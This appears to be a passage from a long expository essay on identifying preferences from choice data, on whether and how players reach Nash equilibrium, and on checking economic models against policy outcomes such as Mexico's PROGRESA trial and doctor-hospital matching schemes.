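An economist doesn't need to know people's preferences if all the preferences that fit the data lead to the same forecast. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, determine when this happens. The table applies some of the changes they consider to the two students. Each entry is the value of course *a* minus the value of course *b*, so a positive number means *a* has the higher value.

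| Change | Nora | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Course *b* pays 1.5 more | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Job X pays 1.5 less each year | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Job X pays 75% less each year | 1 | −0.5 |
| The courses lead to each other's jobs | 1 | −3 |

Adding a known amount to a payoff has the same effect on both students, because the terms in the shaping formula still cancel. A percentage cut affects them differently, because its size depends on a payoff that researchers can't infer from the data. Researchers can generally also predict the effect of removing an option, but usually not the effect of giving one group another group's payoffs.

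The same distinction matters in a model of firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers can't use firms' choices alone to separate the cost of entering, the fixed costs of staying and the scrap value a firm recovers when it leaves, so they usually set one of them to zero. If they set fixed costs to zero, they overestimate profits, and must then overestimate entry costs and scrap values to match the observed choices. Their model fits as well as the true one would, but it overstates the value of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs, and so overpredicts how many firms will enter and leave. If they set the scrap value to zero instead, the predicted effect can even be in the wrong direction.

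Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar problem in Paul Scott's published model of American farmland, which set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. They were able to reject those zeros after adding data on farmland sale prices, which reflect what owners expect to earn from the land. The original and revised models still gave the same prediction of how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns. But for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, their predictions differed even in the direction of the response. The test does, however, rely on assumptions about the land market.

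Knowing how people will behave isn't always enough to know how well off they will be. If a government abolished job X and moved everyone who held it to job Y, there would be no choice to forecast, but Nora would lose nothing and Ivan would lose 2 every year.

### A second environment

Researchers can learn more by watching the same people after a change. Let *d* be how much more a student enjoys course *a* than course *b*, and let *j* be the total discounted value of having job X instead of job Y. From how often each student makes each choice before the college swaps the placements, researchers can infer that *d* + *j* = 1 for both students. From the choices after the swap, they can infer that *d* − *j* = 1 for Nora and *d* − *j* = −3 for Ivan. Solving each student's two equations gives *d* = 1 and *j* = 0 for Nora, and *d* = −1 and *j* = 2 for Ivan.

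Rawat and Rust report a general result of this kind by Cao and colleagues, who proved that a researcher can identify the rewards up to a constant from behavior in two environments if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. However, the students have to know about the swap, and their tastes must stay the same. The researcher also has to know the discount factor to say what job X is worth each year. If *j* is 2, job X is worth 2 a year at a discount factor of 0.5, but only about 0.22 at 0.9. A second environment doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because their observer already knows how the person behaves everywhere.

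When a second environment isn't available, researchers have to restrict the rewards. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a standard imitation method, but it learned to crawl with a method designed to separate the reward from the effects of the original environment. The guarantee for that method holds only if the reward depends on the state and not on the action. For the students before the swap, this restriction would imply a payoff of 1 for each year in job X, which is wrong for both of them.

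Lee and colleagues used a more specific restriction in a study of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can always stop, and the researchers assumed that one who does gets zero utility from then on. This assumption let them separate a reader's enjoyment of the current chapter from her interest in the next one.

### Ranges instead of single answers

Some uses of an inferred reward function don't require a unique one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function would go undetected in each kind of data, and which would make no difference to each use. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if nothing it leaves undetermined matters for that purpose. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) applies the same idea to statistical estimates,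 which need no arbitrary zero point if they come out the same for every reward function that fits. Rawat and Rust report that researchers at Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This application may be fairly forgiving, because most of the recommendations presumably concern roads where conditions are much as they were when the drivers made their trips.

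If the answer depends on something the data don't determine, researchers can report a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the narrowest range of payoffs, behaviour or welfare consistent with the data and assumptions.

In the student example, suppose a researcher has data only from before the swap, so she knows that *d* + *j* = 1, and she assumes that *d* is between −1 and 1. After the swap, the difference in value between the courses will be *d* − *j*, or 2*d* − 1, which could be anything from −3 to 1. She can therefore forecast that a student will choose course *a* between 5% and 73% of the time.

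That range is too wide to be much use to the college, so she may be tempted to add assumptions. If she assumes that nobody finds course *a* less pleasant than course *b*, *d* is at least 0 and the range narrows to between 27% and 73%. The new assumption fits all her data, but it is false of Ivan, who will choose course *a* 5% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning carries the same risk when researchers treat every mistake as random noise. They will conclude that the man who forgets his pension form every month doesn't want a pension.

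## Whether players reach equilibrium, and what would bring it about

A shopper can read the prices before she decides what to buy. A player in a game has to decide without knowing what the others will do, and their best choices depend on hers. Game theorists deal with this circle by looking for strategies that fit together. A set of strategies s*, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*)

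for every player *i* and every other strategy sᵢ that *i* could use, where s₋ᵢ* stands for what everyone else is doing. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't describe how players arrive at these strategies. When the fine in the inspection game doubled, the equilibrium inspection rate halved, although the inspector had no reason of her own to change it. If real inspectors also cut their inspections by half, some process must lead them to do so.

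### What the players would have to know

Knowledge is one thing that might bring players to equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, look for the least that players must know for their strategies to be in equilibrium. Their simplest result is that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows her own payoffs and what the others are choosing, and is rational in the sense that she maximises expected utility given her beliefs. This follows almost directly from the definition of Nash equilibrium.

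Their main results concern players who don't know one another's choices. On their reading, nobody tosses a coin. Each player picks a definite action, and a mixed strategy describes what the other players think she might do. They call these probabilities conjectures, and they say that a player knows something if she gives it probability 1. The conditions depend on the number of players:

- With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know both sets of payoffs, know that both are rational, and know both conjectures.
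- With three or more, everyone must again know all the payoffs and know that all the players are rational. The conjectures must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Finally, the players need a common prior, so that they assign different probabilities only because they have different information. All the others then share one conjecture about each player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

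To prove the two-player case, suppose Colin thinks Rowena might play Top. He knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he knows that she is rational, so Top must be one of her best replies to that conjecture. The same reasoning applies to every action she thinks he might take. Each conjecture therefore contains only best replies to the other.

An example shows why larger games need a common prior. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails, and a third player, Matt, can take a sure 2 or a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and nothing otherwise. Everyone thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails. But Matt also thinks their coins will match three times out of four, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. The payoffs, the conjectures and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. Yet this isn't a Nash equilibrium, because in equilibrium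 the players choose independently, so the coins would match half the time and the bet would be worth only 1.5.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger don't offer them as causes either, and describe their approach as "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." The difficult condition is knowledge of other people's conjectures. Their example of how someone might acquire it is a woman buying a car who has seen the same statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger don't want to make too much of this story, but it suggests that such knowledge could come from a record of how people behaved in the past.

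### Whether rational players must expect equilibrium

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, apply the subjective view of probability to games. On this view, a player's probabilities are her own and need only be consistent. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) summarises their argument that a player should maximise expected utility given her beliefs about the others' moves, but that no standard of rationality determines how she should form those beliefs. Whether her opponents are rational is an empirical question. For example, a hunter who has watched her partner chase every passing hare should hunt hares herself, even though hunting deer together is an equilibrium they both prefer.

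The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this discards important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, describes the exchange as a conflict between a theory that allows any consistent beliefs and one in which equilibrium determines them.

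Harsanyi is right that a player who has this information should use it, but it often rules out very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that rational players who reason about each other as rational will use only rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the opponent will do, and that belief can be justified in the same way at every further step of reasoning. In the inspection game with a fine of 10, every action is a best reply to an action that is itself a best reply, so every action is rationalizable. The argument therefore does not imply an inspection rate of one half.

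Kadane and Larkey therefore seem right about what rationality requires. But their player can't choose until she has some beliefs about the other players, and an economist can't forecast her choice without knowing those beliefs. Past play is an obvious source of such beliefs.

### Learning from past play

In the best-known model of learning, called fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will use each action as often as he has used it so far:

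belief that he plays *a* next = (rounds in which he played *a*) / (rounds so far)

In fictitious play, each player makes her best reply to the frequencies of her opponent's past moves. If both players' frequencies settle down, they settle on a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies do settle down.

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that players need not approach equilibrium in other games through fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the other has made each choice so far. In a version of his example, two players each name 1, 2 or 3. Row wins 1 if the numbers match. Column wins 1 if her number is one step above his, counting 1 as the step above 3. Otherwise both get nothing. In the only equilibrium, both players name each number a third of the time. But if Row starts by naming 1, Column learns to name 2,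 Row eventually follows her to 2, Column moves on to 3, and the cycle continues. Before either player switches, a new number has to overtake the lead that another built up in earlier rounds, so each spell lasts longer than the one before and the frequencies never settle. Together the players win more often than they would in equilibrium, because one of them wins every round of the cycle, while in equilibrium neither wins in a third of the rounds.

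Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that the failure to converge extends beyond fictitious play. They consider players who adjust their strategies continuously, and call the dynamics uncoupled if each player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and her own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. This covers nearly every ordinary kind of learning, because people can often see what others do without knowing what they want. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth uncoupled dynamics guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium, even across some small families of similar games that each have only one equilibrium. They don't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the result would also hold for more rational players.

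One of their proofs uses a game with three players and two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays 50/50. Suppose player 1 has drifted to 51/49 while the others are still at 50/50. Changing only player 3's payoffs slightly gives a second game in which this is the equilibrium, so any dynamics that reach equilibrium there must leave player 1 at 51/49. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so if the dynamics are uncoupled, she must also stay at 51/49 in the original game. She therefore never corrects her own drift, and the same is true of the other two players. For the equilibrium to be stable, every small disturbance must die out, so all the growth rates of the disturbances must be negative. But the growth rates add up to the sum of the players' reactions to their own drift, which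 is zero, so they can't all be negative.

In Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result, rational players who know their own payoffs and everyone's current strategies must be in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that, oddly, an uncoupled learner uses the same information, but it isn't enough to lead her to an equilibrium if play doesn't start at one.

Despite the theorem, some uncoupled dynamics converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies. Others spend most of their time near an equilibrium but keep leaving it. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in which no one randomises, whenever the game has one. These players are searching by trial and error,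 and the result doesn't show that people search this way or that they would finish in a reasonable time.

### Selection among several equilibria

Equilibrium might also come about without anyone learning anything, if strategies that do well spread through a population and the others die out. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain that payoffs in such models represent how fast a strategy spreads. Suppose many hunters meet in random pairs. A shared deer is again worth 2, and a hare is worth *h*. If *x* is the share of deer hunters, the standard equation for selection is

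dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − h)

With *h* = 1, a population with more than half deer hunters ends up hunting only deer, and one with fewer than half ends up hunting only hares. Both results are equilibria. A half-and-half population is an equilibrium too, but the slightest change in *x* will move it toward one of the extremes.

Suppose hares become more valuable and *h* rises to 1.5. The threshold moves from 1/2 to 3/4. A population with 60% deer hunters was heading toward hunting only deer, but will now end up hunting only hares. An analyst couldn't have predicted this from the list of equilibria alone, because hunting only deer and hunting only hares are equilibria both before and after the change. An analyst who looked at the mixed equilibrium might even expect more deer hunting, since its share of deer hunters rises from 1/2 to 3/4. To predict the effect, the analyst has to know where the population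 starts and how it moves.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Nash equilibrium loses much of its appeal when a game has several equilibria, because some mechanism must then lead all the players to expect the same one. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people may use focal points, such as the names of the strategies or a shared past, which a payoff table leaves out. If he is right, renaming the strategies could change the outcome even if the payoffs stay the same. In the stag hunt, players who can talk beforehand may also settle on hunting deer because both prefer it, though it isn't clear that talking has this effect in other games.

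Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen cite Steven Kuhn's argument that selection can favor one strategy over another only if the payoffs of the people using them are comparable, and that ordinary utilities are not comparable between people. Numbers of offspring and profits are. It is less clear what would be compared when people choose how to vote. Hart and Mas-Colell also list the usual selection dynamics among those that don't always lead to equilibrium.

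### Raising one payoff from 80 to 320

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested equilibrium by changing payoffs in games that people played only once. One was a version of matching pennies, with Row's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *X*, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

With *X* = 80, Row wants to be in the top left or bottom right cell and Column wants to avoid them. As in the inspection game, each player must therefore randomise so that the other is indifferent.

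If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Top gives Row *qX* + 40(1 − *q*) and Bottom gives 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*). Setting these equal gives *q* = 40/*X*. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Left gives Column 40*p* + 80(1 − *p*) and Right gives 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which are equal when *p* = 1/2. The value of *p* doesn't depend on *X*, so raising Row's payoff *X* from 80 to 320 should leave Row at 50/50 and cut Column's use of Left from 1/2 to 1/8.

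Goeree and Holt also tried *X* = 44. With 25 people in each role, the percentages were:

| Row's payoff *X* | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| 320 | 50 | 96 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 44 | 50 | 8 | 91 | 80 |

The first row fits the theory, but players who picked at random would have produced the same result. When *X* changed, Row's choices changed greatly, although the theory predicts no change. Economists call this an own-payoff effect. Column's choices came close to the prediction, but probably for a different reason. In the theory, Column plays Right seven times in eight because that keeps Row indifferent between Top and Bottom. The actual players more likely guessed that Row would go for the 320. With 96% of Rows playing Top, Right was worth 78.4 to Column on average and Left only 41.6.

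The Rows didn't make a mistake either. Since 16% of Columns played Left, Top was worth 84.8 on average and Bottom 73.6. In Aumann and Brandenburger's terms, Column's equilibrium conjecture would have been that Row was equally likely to play Top or Bottom. A Column who believed this would have been badly wrong about the Rows in this experiment.

The subjects played only once, so they had no chance to learn. In a 1995 experiment by Jack Ochs, people played similar games many times, and the own-payoff effect became weaker but didn't disappear. In the inspection game, the fine is one of the violator's own payoffs. If people react to a higher fine as Goeree and Holt's subjects reacted to *X*, violations will fall at first, regardless of the equilibrium, and inspections will probably fall as well.

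### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Harsanyi's argument does little to narrow down play in matching pennies, because every action is rationalizable. Common belief in rationality narrows play much more in the guessing game, where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. The target can't exceed 66.7, so a guess above that can never do better than 66.7. If nobody guesses above 66.7, nobody should guess above 44.4, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium.

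Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). The average first guess was about 37 when the target was two-thirds of the average, and about 27 when it was half the average. No one started with 0 in either version. A player who trusted the theory and guessed 0 would have done badly in the two-thirds version, because the target was about 24.5. She would have done better to follow Kadane and Larkey's advice and form a realistic view of the other players.

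Nagel explained the guesses by the number of steps people reason, an idea now known as the level-k model. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level just below:

aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁)

In the guessing game, level 0 averages 50 and level *k* guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which is 33.3 for level 1 and 22.2 for level 2. Many first guesses were near these numbers. The guesses fell toward 0 over four rounds, with the results announced after each. Nagel found that people took about the same number of steps of reasoning in each round, starting from the previous round's average. The group therefore moved toward equilibrium without its members working out the argument for it.

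The model also does well on Goeree and Holt's games. At *X* = 320, a level-1 Row expects Left half the time and picks Top, which is worth 180 against 60 for Bottom. A level-1 Column expects Row to pick Top half the time and is indifferent. A level-2 Column expects Top and picks Right, while a level-2 Row expects Column to be indifferent and still picks Top. If 32% of the players are at level 1 and 68% at level 2, all the Rows play Top and 16% of the Columns play Left. Those shares were fitted to Column's choices, so matching those choices doesn't test the model. The same shares can be tested at *X* = 44, where they predict 0% Top and 84% Left. The observed figures were 8% and 80%, and equilibrium predicts 50% and 91%.

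### Players who sometimes get it wrong

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a different repair in 1995, called quantal response equilibrium. Players choose better actions more often, but not always. In the usual version, player *i* picks action *a* with probability

Pᵢ(a) = exp(λ·EUᵢ(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ·EUᵢ(b))

where the sum covers all of *i*'s actions *b*, and EUᵢ is expected utility given the probabilities with which the others really choose. At λ = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as λ grows the players approach a Nash equilibrium. This is the logit model from the example of the two students, except that everyone's probabilities now have to be consistent with everyone else's.

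At *X* = 320, Row's expected payoff from Top exceeds that from Bottom by 320*q* − 40, and Column's expected payoff from Left exceeds that from Right by 40 − 80*p*. With λ = 0.03, solving the two equations gives about 85% Top and 30% Left. The model therefore predicts an own-payoff effect, which Nash equilibrium does not. But no value of λ raises Top much above 85%, and the observed figure was 96%. At *X* = 44, Top never falls much below 35%, and the observed figure was 8%. A modeller could improve the fit by adding risk aversion or different kinds of noise, though without limits on the noise the model can fit almost anything.

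Quantal response equilibrium also does not explain what would bring equilibrium about. Its players make mistakes in choosing, but their expectations about one another are correct on average, and something would have to make those expectations correct. Level-k models do not require anything to coordinate players' expectations, because the expectations are usually wrong.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two models by multiplying every payoff by ten. Level-k players would choose as before. If λ stayed at 0.03, the quantal response model would predict that the share of players choosing Top would fall from 85% to about 58%, because players would lose more by making mistakes.

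### Tennis servers and penalty takers

Students who play an unfamiliar game once may be the wrong people to test. A professional tennis player has served many thousands of times to opponents who try to guess where the ball will go. She also has a reason to vary her serves that the one-shot theory doesn't provide, which is that opponents would soon notice if she always served to the same side. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, who ask why a player who is indifferent between two actions should randomise, report Ariel Rubinstein's observation that for this reason a real server isn't indifferent between mixing and always serving to one side.

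*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Mark Walker and John Wooders, 2001) studied ten long tennis matches between top men. It treated each server's serves from each side of the court as a separate game, giving 40 games. If the players are in equilibrium, a server should win equally often whether he serves to the left or the right. Walker and Wooders could reject this at the 5% level in only one of the 40 games, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. But the servers switched between left and right more often than they would have if they had chosen at random.

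Equal win rates are mainly a test of the receiver's play. If a server wins more often on the left, the receiver is guarding the left too little. The server's own mixture is supposed to make the receiver indifferent between guarding left and right, but the researchers couldn't check that because they couldn't see which way the receiver was leaning.

Penalty kicks reveal more, because both players' choices are visible. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 of them from professional football. Most kickers have a stronger side, and the table gives the percentage of kicks that scored:

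| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| **Kick to stronger side** | 92.9 | 69.9 |

Given these numbers, the kickers should choose their weaker side 38.5% of the time and the goalkeepers should go there 42.0% of the time. The kickers actually chose it 40.0% of the time and the goalkeepers 42.3%. Palacios-Huerta also examined 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each faced at least 30 penalties. Their success rates were statistically the same on both sides, and he found no sign that their choices depended on their previous ones.

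The combined frequencies are impressive, but the tests of individual players are weak. For a kicker who takes 20 penalties to each side and scores about 80% of the time, a gap of less than about 25 percentage points between the scoring rates on the two sides wouldn't be statistically significant. The small number of tennis matches caused a similar problem.

Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, used nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 professional tennis matches. They showed that the tests in earlier studies aren't valid for samples of this size and developed a new test that better detects receivers who depart from equilibrium. The men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and the women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium than lower-ranked ones.

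### Whether experience is the missing cause

Experience could plausibly produce these results without any knowledge of game theory. If serves to the left start winning more points, the server will use them more and the receiver will begin to lean left, until the advantage disappears. Tennis and penalties are also two-player games that are practically zero-sum, one of the families of games for which Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not rule out successful learning. Players' success in learning these games is little reason to expect the same of three firms or five political parties.

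The link with ranking also has more than one possible explanation. Better players may have learned more, predictable players may have lost too often to rise in the rankings, or the same talent may make someone both hard to predict and good at tennis. The link doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody randomly assigned players to different amounts of practice.

Some researchers have instead tested experts in a game new to them. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, reported that professional footballers came close to equilibrium in laboratory games, while students did not. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested professional footballers, poker players and bridge players and found that they generally did not play close to equilibrium. If experience does bring players to equilibrium, it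 may do so only in the game where they gained it.

A sharper test would change a payoff in the experts' game, as Goeree and Holt did in theirs. Suppose kickers improved until they never missed on their weaker side when the goalkeeper went the other way, so that 95.0 in the table became 100. An own-payoff effect would make them shoot to that side more often, but in equilibrium they should shoot there less often, 35.5% of the time instead of 38.5%, because goalkeepers would guard that side more. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 penalties before the change and 2,000 after it to detect a shift of three percentage points. They would have to pool many kickers, or wait for a change with a larger effect, such as a new rule about where the goalkeeper may stand.

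## Forecasts of policies and institutions checked against outcomes

Governments often change people's payoffs by introducing new policies. An economist can fit a model to data from the years before a policy, forecast the policy's effect and compare the forecast with what happened. An accurate forecast is much better evidence for the model's causal claims than a good fit to old data, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit old data even if its causal claims are wrong.

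In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues forecast how many commuters would use BART, a new rail system around San Francisco. From a survey of how commuters travelled before it opened, they predicted that 6.3% would take the train, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual share was 6.2%. McFadden said in his Nobel lecture that they had been lucky to come so close.

### The price of sending a child to school

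In 1997 the Mexican government introduced PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The monthly payment rose with grade, from 70 pesos in grade 3 to 225 for a boy and 255 for a girl in grade 9. To measure the effect, the government randomly chose 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to wait about two years.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, set out to forecast the result without data from families who had received the subsidy. School was free, so they could not observe how families responded to different fees. But children who attend school give up wages, and wages varied, so they could instead observe how families responded to differences in wages.

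In the simplest version of the argument, a family has one child who can earn *w*. The family values school at α + ε, where ε differs between families, so it sends the child to school if α + ε is at least *w*. If the government pays *b* for attendance, the family sends the child if α + ε is at least *w* − *b*. A subsidy of 50 therefore has the same effect on attendance as a wage that is 50 lower, so a researcher who knows how attendance varies with wages can forecast the effect of the subsidy.

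The argument also works if richer families value school differently. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, a review of studies that combine models with trials, explain the method with a welfare benefit. Applied to schooling, it starts from the family's spending money. If parents earn *y*, and *s* is 1 when the child attends school and 0 when the child works, the family has

*y* + *w*(1 − *s*) + *bs* = (*y* + *b*) + (*w* − *b*)(1 − *s*)

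A family with an income of 1,000, a child's wage of 300 and a subsidy of 100 faces the same choice as an unsubsidised family with an income of 1,100 and a child's wage of 200. Both have 1,100 to spend if the child studies and 1,300 if the child works. The researcher can therefore use what families of the second kind do to predict what the first would do, provided that families with different wages and incomes don't also have hidden differences in how they value school.

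The model Todd and Wolpin estimated is much more elaborate. Each year a married couple decides whether to have another baby and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will study, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. Couples plan ahead and belong to one of three hidden types with different preferences. To separate the effects of wages from those of preferences, Todd and Wolpin partly use the distance to the nearest city, which they assume affects what children can earn but not what their parents want.

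### How the forecast compared with the trial

Almost all children under 12 attended school even without the subsidy. The model predicted 97.1% attendance for both sexes in the subsidised villages, and the actual figures were 98.5% for girls and 98.7% for boys. The older children were therefore the main test of the model. In the table, attendance is in per cent and effects are in percentage points.

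| Ages 12–15 | Actual attendance with subsidy | Predicted attendance with subsidy | Effect in the trial | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Girls** | 74.4 | 74.9 | 7.9 to 11.5 | 10.9 to 11.7 |
| **Boys** | 76.3 | 77.1 | 3.1 to 6.8 | 10.7 to 12.1 |

The trial's estimates depend on whether researchers compare the subsidised villages with the control villages, with the same villages a year earlier, or with both. The model's estimates vary by group of families and by year.

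The predicted attendance rates are very close to the actual ones, but the predicted effect for boys is much too large. The model came close on boys' attendance with the subsidy because two errors offset each other. It underestimated how many boys would attend without a subsidy (68.8% instead of 72.5% in the control villages in 1998) and overestimated how many more the subsidy would attract. Todd and Wolpin calculate the effect differently, by subtracting actual attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. That gives 6.4 to 10.1 percentage points for girls and 7.7 to 10.8 for boys, still too high for boys. The forecasts were also less accurate at ages 14 and 15, when they were off by about six points for girls and four for boys.

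The trial effects used to check the model are imprecise. Todd and Wolpin studied only families without farm produce to sell, which left roughly 180 to 280 older children of each sex in each group, so the standard error of each measured effect is about four percentage points or more. In the full trial, which includes farming families, the effect on boys was larger than in this subsample and similar to the effect on girls, so chance may explain part of the model's apparent error.

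This was not a forecast in the same sense as McFadden's, either. Todd and Wolpin left the subsidised families out of the estimation, but other researchers had already reported the trial's results. Todd and Wolpin also chose the exact form of the parents' utility function partly by how well it fitted the remaining data. A forecast made before anyone knew the results would have been stronger evidence.

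Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, challenged the assumption that a peso of subsidy has the same effect as a peso off the wage. They estimated a different model for boys from both groups of villages, which let them measure the effects of the grant and the wage separately. In their main version, the coefficient on the grant was about four times the size of the coefficient on the wage, and they firmly rejected the assumption that the two were equal and opposite. When they imposed that assumption and used only the control villages, the model predicted an average effect of 3.1 points, against 5 in the trial.

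So of the two models that treated the grant as a wage cut, one overestimated the effect on boys and the other underestimated it. The models covered different families and ages, but the contrast suggests that the price argument predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Attanasio and colleagues also found that the programme raised children's wages by about 6%, because fewer children were looking for work. The higher wages should have drawn some children back out of school, which Todd and Wolpin's forecast did not account for.

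Both teams used their models to evaluate a policy that the trial did not include. Since nearly all children in the early grades attend school anyway, the government could stop payments for those grades and pay more for the later ones. Todd and Wolpin calculated that this would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about 25% at roughly the same cost. Attanasio and colleagues calculated that it could nearly double the effect on older boys' enrolment. It is reassuring that such different models both predict an improvement, but only a trial of the new payments could check how large it would be. Attanasio and colleagues report that the Mexican government had begun to pilot versions of this policy.

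### Other forecasts from held-out data

Some models in Todd and Wolpin's review did very well. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan fitted a model to Indian teachers whose pay depended on attendance, and it accurately predicted the attendance of teachers on flat pay. Miller, de Paula and Valente modelled contraceptive choices in Mozambique using women's own estimates of the risk of pregnancy. To test the effect of a change in beliefs, they then told a random group the true risk. Among women who had underestimated it, the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the model had predicted 4.8.

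Other models failed. Choi fitted six versions of a model of work and welfare to the control group of a Minnesota trial that let welfare recipients keep more of what they earned. Some fitted that group very well. The treated group worked substantially fewer hours, but the models predicted either a small fall or a rise. A model by Lise, Seitz and Smith accurately predicted how many people a Canadian earnings supplement would move from welfare into work in British Columbia, but predicted too many in New Brunswick.

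Angelucci and Attanasio studied PROGRESA's later expansion to Mexican cities. Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, so a standard model predicted that the cash would reduce that share, but it rose. They suspect this happened because the government paid mothers, who may bargain with their husbands over how to spend the money. The model treats the household as a single agent, and its estimates remained stable only for households headed by single women. If Angelucci and Attanasio are right, the single-agent assumption was the mistake, and it would have been hard to detect before a policy changed which spouse held the money.

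A successful forecast also doesn't confirm every part of a model. Leite, Narayan and Skoufias forecast PROGRESA's effects reliably with a much cruder model, in which families don't plan ahead and decide about each child separately. The elaborate model's success is therefore evidence that families respond to the cost of schooling, but little evidence that they solve a planning problem that runs until the mother is 59.

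### Matching doctors with hospitals

Designing an institution is harder than forecasting the effect of a subsidy, because new rules can change everyone's strategy at once. The best-known example is the match that assigns new American doctors to hospital training posts. In the 1940s, hospitals competed by making offers earlier and earlier, at one point almost two years before graduation. In the early 1950s, the profession introduced a central clearinghouse. Students and hospitals submitted ranked lists of each other to it.

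The economist Alvin Roth later argued that the clearinghouse lasted because its matchings were stable. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to the partners they got. Such a pair would have a reason to make a private deal, and others might then do the same.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 how to find a stable matching by deferred acceptance. Each doctor applies to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps its favourite applicants, up to its number of posts, and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and hospitals may drop someone they had kept for someone they prefer. The process ends when no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply. If a doctor prefers some hospital to the one she got, she must already have applied there and been rejected in favour of people it preferred, so the hospital has no reason to make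 a deal with her.

The American clearinghouse had used an equivalent procedure, with hospitals making the offers, for a decade before Gale and Shapley's paper. The clearinghouse's designers therefore did not rely on the theory that later explained its success.

British regions had the same problem with early offers and tried different schemes in the 1960s and 1970s. Newcastle multiplied the rank a doctor gave a hospital by the rank the hospital gave her, and made the matches with the lowest products first. Suppose Ann ranks City first and Park second, while City ranks her fourth and Park ranks her first. The product is 4 for City and 2 for Park, so she goes to Park. If City's three favourites go elsewhere, it may end up with Ben, whom it ranked fifth. Ann and City would both have preferred to be matched with each other. They could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand to list only each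 other, and eventually about 80% of the lists in Newcastle contained only one name.

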